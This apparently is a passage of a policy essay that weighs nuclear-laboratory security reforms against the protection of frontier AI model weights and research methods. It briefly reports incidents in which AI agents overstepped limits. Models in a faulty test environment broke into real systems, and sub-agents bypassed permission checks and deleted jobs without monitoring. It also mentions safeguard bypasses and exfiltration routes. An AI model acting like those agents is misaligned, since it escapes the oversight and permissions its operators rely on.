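Thieves would want AI model weights because they contain the results of all the data, research and computing that went into training, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organization RAND (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure its designers choose before training. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

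| | Warhead designs | Model weights | Research methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Hundreds of megabytes, in Lee's case | Terabytes | A few pages, or a conversation |
| Who needs them | A small group of weapons specialists | Computers that serve customers around the clock | Many researchers and engineers |
| How long they stay valuable | Decades | Often months | Until rivals discover or publish them |

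Weights can go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6 its best model, and by August it had a much stronger one, Mythos 5. By contrast, the W-88 was still the most advanced US warhead more than ten years after China obtained information about it. A thief who needs a year to copy a model may therefore end up with an outdated one. It could still be dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability after a better model comes out.

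### Where developers stand on RAND's scale

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 covers the routine operations of the most capable states. A company at SL5 could plausibly stop even those states' top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

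Anthropic's published descriptions of its security rule out SL4 and SL5. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it protected its most capable models against most criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It excluded state attackers and "sophisticated insiders" from that claim. The second exclusion is broad because Anthropic defines these insiders by access rather than skill, including anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Lee, who used weapons codes in his job, would have met the equivalent definition at Los Alamos. Excluding these insiders makes it doubtful that Anthropic fully meets SL3.

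Until May 2025, Anthropic's security commitments excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, according to its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026). In August 2026, the company said that no leading developer could yet stop the attackers it excludes, as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reported. Anthropic knows its own defenses far better than its rivals', so its statement is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about other developers.

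Thiergart and her colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) hoped to make this possible within three years. Ten months later, the group's first draft standard gave the date as 2028 or 2029, so the target may already have slipped.

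### Keeping weights off researchers' computers

The SL5 draft's version of diskless computing is a "weight enclave," an isolated group of computers that holds the weights and does all the work that requires reading them. Researchers outside the enclave can send the model a question and receive its answer, but they cannot open the weights file.

This would stop an employee from doing what Lee did, and a hacker who took over a researcher's laptop would find no weights on it. Most researchers would lose little because, as RAND notes, most uses of a model don't require free access to its weights. In October 2024, Anthropic was already planning research tools that worked without such access.

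The burden would fall mainly on researchers who study or change a model's internals. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so they would have to finish each program, have it tested and get it cryptographically signed before running it. Someone who normally tries twenty small changes in an afternoon might manage one or two. These researchers would have a valid complaint, as did the Los Alamos physicists whose graphics broke up on early terminals, and a company would need to build them better tools before taking away the old ones.

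At Los Alamos, moving the data onto servers left system administrators with a great deal of power over it. Thiergart and colleagues propose to limit this power with specially designed AI chips:

1. The weights reach the chip in encrypted form.
2. The chip checks that the program about to run carries an approved signature.
3. It blocks the host computer, which the administrator controls, from reading its memory.
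4. It decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
5. It encrypts the results before letting the host read its memory again.

An administrator who copied the files would get only encrypted data. But current chips do not fully provide this protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, the memory barrier depends partly on the host's main processor, and the commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks on the chip. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so companies that want them by 2028 have to ask for them well in advance.

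### Guarded copying stations

Companies sometimes need to move a whole model, for example to a new data center. Under the SL5 draft, each enclave stays in one building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. At least one custodian, a person with the highest level of trust, must take part in any operation on the weights. The central vault at Los Alamos served a similar purpose.

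An engineer could then no longer start a large transfer alone at night, and someone who stole a drive would also need its key. But companies may want to train one model across several sites, which have to exchange updates throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest the sites could exchange drives once a day, but they call this idea speculative and acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

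The drives would also bring back the portable media that the weapons laboratories spent years removing. The danger is smaller here because a company that makes a handful of encrypted drives a month can track every one, whereas Los Alamos once had more than 80,000 items to count.

### Separate networks

The draft also requires an air gap between the network used to develop and train the most sensitive models and the internet or any other outside network. A hacker abroad could reach the isolated network only with help from an insider or through tampered equipment.

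This is much harder for a company that sells access to its models. Customers must reach a model online, so a company that sells the same model it keeps behind the air gap needs another copy outside. A thief would presumably go after that copy. The draft therefore suits a model used only for a company's own research better than one offered to the public.

Isolation can work for a limited group of customers. A government version of Claude runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and works from an approved network.

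Anthropic is still finding out how much isolation would slow its own research. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It had put less effort into physical security but planned to start running models for users in isolated environments soon. The roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, which is the number other companies would most need.

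Researchers would also wait longer for outside data. Under the SL5 draft, anything from outside would first go to a separate staging area for screening, because attackers can hide instructions or harmful patterns in code and training data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by skilled adversaries.

Companies also have to keep checking that an isolated network really is isolated. Los Alamos left its networks poorly separated for years. In 2026, a similar fault in an outside company's test environment for Claude let models reach the internet and break into real computer systems in three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

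### A hundred days to copy a model

Even if an intruder gets into an enclave, the company can limit how fast data leaves it. Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day out of the enclave, copying the file out takes at least 100 days.

The same division gives very different results for other secrets and other routes:

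| What leaves | Amount of data | Shortest time at 10 gigabytes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full model | 1 terabyte | 100 days |
| The model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 50 days |
| The full model, split among ten enclaves with the same cap | 100 gigabytes from each | 10 days |
| Lee's weapons files | 800 megabytes | Under 2 hours |
| A 2,000-word explanation of a training method | About 12 kilobytes | A tenth of a second |

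A cap on outgoing data is useful for weights because they are much larger than most of what legitimately leaves the enclave. It would hardly have slowed Lee down. Anthropic already limits outgoing data at the network level. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

A low cap on outgoing data is difficult to maintain while serving customers. If 100 million people each receive 1,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the model sends out 600 gigabytes of text daily. With a cap that high, a thief who could use all of it could copy a one-terabyte model in 40 hours. The SL5 draft assumes that a model is much larger than the output it has to send. To keep the output small, companies could remove the model's intermediate reasoning or combine results before sending them out.

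A hundred days helps only if someone notices the transfer within that time. Software at Los Alamos flagged Lee's transfers, but nobody acted on the alerts.

The cap has no effect on a portable drive, because the data never crosses the network. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy the whole model in about 33 minutes. A company has to prevent this with other measures, such as sealed ports, encrypted weights and guards at the door.

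The cap also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the rival's model. If each transcript is 5,000 words long, the whole set is about 300 megabytes and would take around 43 minutes to send at the capped rate. The resulting imitation is usually weaker than the original. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as companies block distillation and other ways of exploiting their models.

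People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained a key that let them use its models without permission, including one of its most capable, Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then the contractors had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

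### Two-person approval

Los Alamos had a two-person rule for its central vault, and at Anthropic a second employee has to approve requests for access to weights. The SL5 draft would enforce such approvals with cryptography, for example by giving each of two people part of a key. It would also require two authorized people to be present at all times in the rooms that house the network.

Requiring a second person's approval stops a dishonest employee acting alone or a hacker who has taken over one account. It does not stop two employees who cooperate, and it is weak if the second person approves everything without checking, like the employees who signed the false inventory sheet at Los Alamos in 2004.

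Anthropic has seen similar carelessness among employees who review some of its coding agent's commands before the agent runs them. The company judged this review weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious. People who approve access to weights might become just as careless if they receive dozens of routine requests a day.

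The main drawback for researchers is waiting for a colleague's approval, which is worst at night or during an emergency. A company can reduce these delays by requiring approval only to read or move the weights, not to run a model. Approvers would then see fewer requests and have more reason to examine each one.

### Labels for people and information

The weapons laboratories required both a clearance and a need to know. Thiergart and colleagues similarly assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Anthropic's 2024 plan also included labels for information and separate permissions for each role, and it covered training techniques as well as weights.

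Labels matter most for research methods, because technical barriers do little to protect them. If only the 20 people working on a new technique know its details, a spy has fewer people to recruit, and investigators have a shorter list of suspects after a leak. But researchers who can't see each other's results may repeat failed experiments or miss a colleague's mistake.

DOE's vague labels and excessive classification are a warning against labeling too much. An AI company would do better to label as restricted only the few methods that would help a rival most, and to remove the label once someone else publishes the method.

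Companies also need to apply these permissions to their own AI models, which now do much of the companies' internal work. In one incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of very sensitive computers. The agent started other agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring system covered these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

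### Two tests in October 2026

Late that month, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems. The exposed data included meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

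Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's rules for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off the access the same day, and that nobody had reached its weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

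If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights held. That is encouraging, but weak evidence of how well the weights would withstand a direct attack, especially if the agents never tried to reach them. The intrusion is more worrying for research methods, because employees may discuss them in meeting notes and Slack messages, which no limit on data leaving the enclave would protect. A company could move its most sensitive discussions onto the isolated network, but researchers would then lose the ordinary office software they use to work with everyone else.

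The other incident involved a hidden audio recorder rather than hacking. On September 30, OpenAI staff found the device in an executive conference room in San Francisco, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. Prosecutors say the room regularly hosted discussions of research and product plans (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*). In November, the Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

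Even perfect controls on the weights might not have stopped the recorder. OpenAI believes someone installed it around September 28, so it could have been there for about two days. Regular searches for listening devices, which Anthropic included in its 2024 plan, can shorten the time a recorder stays in place. The SL5 draft would ban microphones, cameras and videoconferencing equipment from its secure rooms, but a company would benefit only if it held its research meetings there and gave up video calls with other offices. A simpler measure, a door that opened only for approved badges, might have been enough in this case because, according to the criminal complaint, the engineer had no authority to enter the conference room.

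## Can reforms made for government laboratories work at private AI companies?

Most of the laboratories' security measures would also work at a private AI company, whose managers can seal computer ports or search conference rooms whenever they choose. The government could order such measures at the weapons laboratories because it owned the sites and wrote the contracts. It has no such control over a private company that answers to investors and sells to the public, so it would need new laws to impose many of these measures. It also has no practical way to replace a company that does badly.

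| Power at the weapons laboratories | Legal basis | Nearest equivalent at an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own the site | Government property | Outside evaluators with access to the company's systems |
| Classify the work | Atomic Energy Act | Confidentiality agreements and internal labels |
| Require clearances | Atomic Energy Act | Background checks, plus export controls on foreign staff |
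| Cut the operator's fee | Contract | Security conditions in government contracts |
| Stop work | Ownership and contract | An export control order |
| Replace the operator | Contract | Buying from another company |

### Property, contracts and investors

Seizing an AI company's buildings would probably not give the government control of every copy of its models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the cloud services that offer the company's models. The President also could not simply seize all these sites. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized private steel mills without authority from Congress.

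Contract penalties work only where the government is a customer. NNSA could cut the University of California's fee by two thirds after the 2004 disk scandal because it paid that fee. An agency that buys AI for classified work can demand guarded servers and staff with security clearances, but those conditions do not protect the copies of the model that the company runs for other customers.

The Defense Department has tried a harsher penalty. It has been fighting Anthropic since February 2026, and the administration has gone to court to designate the company a "supply chain risk," according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company can lose business because of this label, but the label does not improve its management, which was DOE's aim in opening the Los Alamos contract to other bidders.

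Investors give AI companies an incentive to protect their secrets that the University of California lacked when it ran Los Alamos. The university didn't own the secrets that could leak from the laboratory, whereas a company whose model weights were stolen could lose much of the value of its investment in training. But investors would bear only part of the harm if, for example, a foreign government used the stolen model for cyberattacks, because most of the damage would be to other people.

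Competition also discourages companies from improving security. A company that accepts 10 percent slower research in return for better security may fall behind a rival that does not. A rule covering every American company would remove most of that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

### Could the government classify AI research?

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. No comparable law covers AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest the act as a precedent but warn that a similar law for AI research could fail in court. Banning publication is a "prior restraint," which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

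Model weights may be easier to regulate than research. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which only give instructions to a machine. They rely on an appeals court decision about an encryption program, which made a similar distinction between two kinds of code. That decision does not bind other courts, and Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

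The law therefore protects research methods least, and technical controls also protect them poorly. But researchers can keep secrets voluntarily. In 1940, before the Manhattan Project, physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. According to a history of classification cited by Mark and Scher, German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

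On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and did not publish their methods.

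This shows that AI companies can treat a discovery almost like a weapons secret without a law requiring it. But the secret may not last. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, and they noted in their statement that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. A company might also be less willing to stay silent about a discovery it could sell.

### Eighteen days in June

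The government came closest to ordering a stand-down at an AI company on June 12, 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected organizations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

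Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised businesses to look for internal tools that automatically sent requests to the two models. Anthropic and its customers bore the costs of the suspension, whereas taxpayers paid almost all the costs when Los Alamos stopped work in 2004.

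The dispute concerned misuse of the models, not theft of their weights. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said this had damaged the government's trust.

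Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license for a certain export. But it cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, then applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. It also had to treat answering a prompt as an export of the model, even though a user never sees the weights and Commerce had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

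The Commerce Department could reply that distillation gives rivals much of a model anyway. The essay doubts this would be enough. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program from its machine-readable code, yet the same rules do not restrict releasing that code to foreigners in the United States. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. A general promise like this is harder for inspectors to check than the changes that came out of the two-week halt to classified computing in 1999, such as seals over hard drives.

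The order had effects beyond Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 it reportedly had permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in practice, although President Trump had stated in his June 2 executive order that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that such a system would require a new law or existing statutory authority.

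Weapons scientists could read the rules they complained were absurd, but the Trump administration did not publish the "voluntary framework" for new AI models that it reportedly finished in August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

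### Foreign staff and clearances

The June order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, except permanent residents. It was harsher in this respect than the 1999 moratorium on foreign visitors, which exempted foreign staff who had already had a background review.

A narrower rule about model weights would have a better legal basis. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, letting a foreign national handle weights is probably a release of technology, which can count as an export even inside the United States. The Commerce Department may therefore already be able to require a license before a foreign employee gets direct access to weights. But it has no standing export category for them, because in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

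Such a rule would not stop a citizen from mishandling secrets, as Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee both did. Companies could also lose some of their best researchers. An AI researcher who dislikes the rules can choose among several rival companies, some of them abroad, while a nuclear weapons designer had only one other American design laboratory to go to.

Extending government clearances to a whole company would be even harder. Agencies normally clear people to see the government's secrets, not a private employer's. Congress could change this, but clearances at weapons facilities have taken one to two years, and a leading AI model can be out of date in six months. Clearing only the few people who can read or move the model's weights would be more practical.

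### Should the government lock AI companies down?

Some people want the government to protect advanced AI the way it protects its most sensitive weapons programs. The most capable models would run only in isolated data centers with military-grade guards. Researchers would work in secure rooms, and the government would vet them thoroughly and then monitor them.

Their best argument is that a private company cannot defend itself against a determined state without help. Only the government can imprison people for leaking official secrets, and it knows far more about foreign spies than any company does. They also argue that tightening security gradually would slow research less than a panicked crackdown after a theft. The history of Los Alamos supports this. The laboratory put off separating its networks properly for years, and then Richardson halted all its classified computing.

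But government control is not enough to secure a laboratory. DOE owned the weapons laboratories for about twenty years before the scandal and still neglected their computer security and counterintelligence.

A supporter of lockdown could fairly answer that DOE was unusually bad at this and that the National Reconnaissance Office did much better. But then success depends on which agency is in charge and whether its managers are held accountable for failures, and a new AI agency could turn out like either one.

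The threat of prison can also make employees afraid to report mistakes, as some at Los Alamos became after Wen Ho Lee's arrest. A company needs those reports to find its weak points.

Private companies can also protect ideas. Some quantitative trading firms reportedly keep secrets that an employee could explain to a rival in an hour. An AI company could similarly share the details of each important method only with the few dozen people who need them.

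The government may help AI companies most by sharing information. Before a researcher travels abroad, the FBI can tell them what foreign scientists are likely to ask, as Curran's officers did for DOE's uranium specialists. The FBI can do this without any control over the company, but the company's staff must trust the FBI enough to talk openly.

### Partnership and company-led standards

Others would rely on cooperation. The James Madison Institute notes that since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. It argues that companies could share especially capable models with CAISI a few weeks early, without a new law. It warns that a regulator with the power to block releases would eventually become a political weapon.

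The administration says it prefers this approach. On September 29, 2026, it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On December 3, the government and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire (2026), in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and standards for controlling models and board reviews are due in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

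These deadlines are much shorter than DOE's were. The companies have about three months from the accord to hire auditors, while the weapons laboratories waited 386 days for a plan after Clinton signed PDD-61. But hiring an auditor is only a first step, and the accord is not binding. Charles Curtis's 1996 initiatives were not in a statute or a contract either, and they faded after he left DOE.

Companies are also writing their own standards. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale would score how much new capability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Engineers who know the systems may well write better rules than officials would, as the Hamre Commission hoped when it recommended that scientists help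 set laboratory policy.

Checking compliance is the harder part. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, a coalition demanded binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The break-in at Y-12 supports this argument, because federal officials there had left the contractors to monitor themselves. But government evaluators can also be too generous, as DOE's were at Los Alamos in the 1990s.

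Inspectors who do not depend on the people they inspect make sense for both government laboratories and AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies accepted these arrangements voluntarily, so they could presumably decline to renew them.

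California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In October, a White House task force told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). "Zero tolerance" at Los Alamos discouraged reporting, so companies' willingness to report will depend a lot on how the task force treats those that admit mistakes.

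### Would secrecy do more harm than theft?

Critics of tight control worry, among other things, that it would slow research on making AI safe, since outsiders often find problems that a company has missed. In June, for instance, Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote in their cryptography statement that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

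This is a good argument for letting outsiders test models, but a weak one against guarding weights, because most testers only need to send a model questions and read its answers. The weapons laboratories kept most of their work unclassified while protecting warhead designs. An AI company could similarly publish its safety research and keep its weights secret.

Critics also fear that controls would help foreign competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and give Chinese rivals an advantage in selling their models abroad. Delaying a release does lose customers immediately, but this concern applies less to controls against theft, because guarding servers mostly inconveniences the company's own researchers.

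The fear that a president could misuse power over AI releases is harder to test against the laboratories' history, because the laboratories did not sell their weapons to the public. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could give one political party early access to a new model, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family has invested. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

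The laboratories' history shows that secrecy can protect officials from scrutiny. It kept outside auditors away from the early weapons program, and contractors went largely unsupervised. A framework that the public cannot read carries the same danger. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### AI companies inside the weapons laboratories

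The government already has its usual powers over some frontier AI, because the weapons laboratories run it on their own computers. Los Alamos uses OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to an article from the think tank CSIS, *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Congress has given DOE $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models for science.

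The companies gain access to scientific data and simulations that exist nowhere else. They could also learn from people who have spent decades keeping secrets off portable media. But a laboratory's guards and isolated networks protect only what is kept at the laboratory, and OpenAI still has to protect its own copies of its models.

CSIS is more worried about data moving between partners whose security varies. A hacker who cannot get into a laboratory may attack a less careful company that holds some of the laboratory's data. Los Alamos had a similar weakness in 2006, when a subcontractor's employee took classified files home. The government might also mistake an attempt to steal a company's software for spying on nuclear systems and retaliate too strongly.

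CSIS recommends requiring identity checks and formal approval for anyone who uses a proposed shared science cloud, and keeping the most sensitive information at the laboratories. It also recommends that Congress renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Both ideas are practical, but the first resembles the laboratories' old need-to-know rule, which worked badly when nobody enforced it.

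### What Congress could add

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three proposals before Congress would give the government clearer authority over AI companies. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

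The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Companies would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also limit how quickly companies increased their models' capabilities.

Placing government evaluators inside an AI company would be the closest equivalent to the federal site offices at the weapons laboratories. Those offices were often too small to do their job, so the evaluators would need enough staff. Someone with authority would also have to act on what they found.

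The draft act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. That is longer than DOE took to send its counterintelligence plan to the laboratories, and AI companies may replace their best models several times in that period. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with measures that some companies already use, such as requiring a second person to approve access to model weights.

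### Which reforms would transfer?

The table sorts the main laboratory reforms by what it would take to use them at an AI company.

| Reform | Could it transfer? | Main condition or obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarded servers instead of local copies | Yes | Researchers need good tools |
| Two-person approval and access logs | Yes | Someone has to read the alerts |
| Counterintelligence briefings | Yes | Staff have to trust the officers |
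| Inspectors who report to the top | Yes | The board has to act on bad news |
| Binding security standards with fines | With a new law | The regulator needs skilled staff |
| Government inspectors with a right of entry | With a new law | Companies can now refuse |
| Orders to stop work over poor security | With a new law | Export controls are a doubtful substitute |
| Clearances for people who handle weights | With a new law | Slow, so best kept to a few people |
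| Classified research methods | With a new law, perhaps | Courts may reject it |
| Routine polygraph screening | No | Federal law has barred most private employers from it since 1988 |
| Government ownership of the site | No | It did not prevent neglect at the laboratories |
| Replacing the operator | No | The company owns the business |

The NNSA law requires laboratory directors to certify security every year, and an AI company could adopt a similar practice without waiting for Congress. Its chief executive could sign a yearly statement about the company's own security commitments, with dates for fixing any faults, and let outside inspectors test it. The board reviews due in January would be a good time to start.
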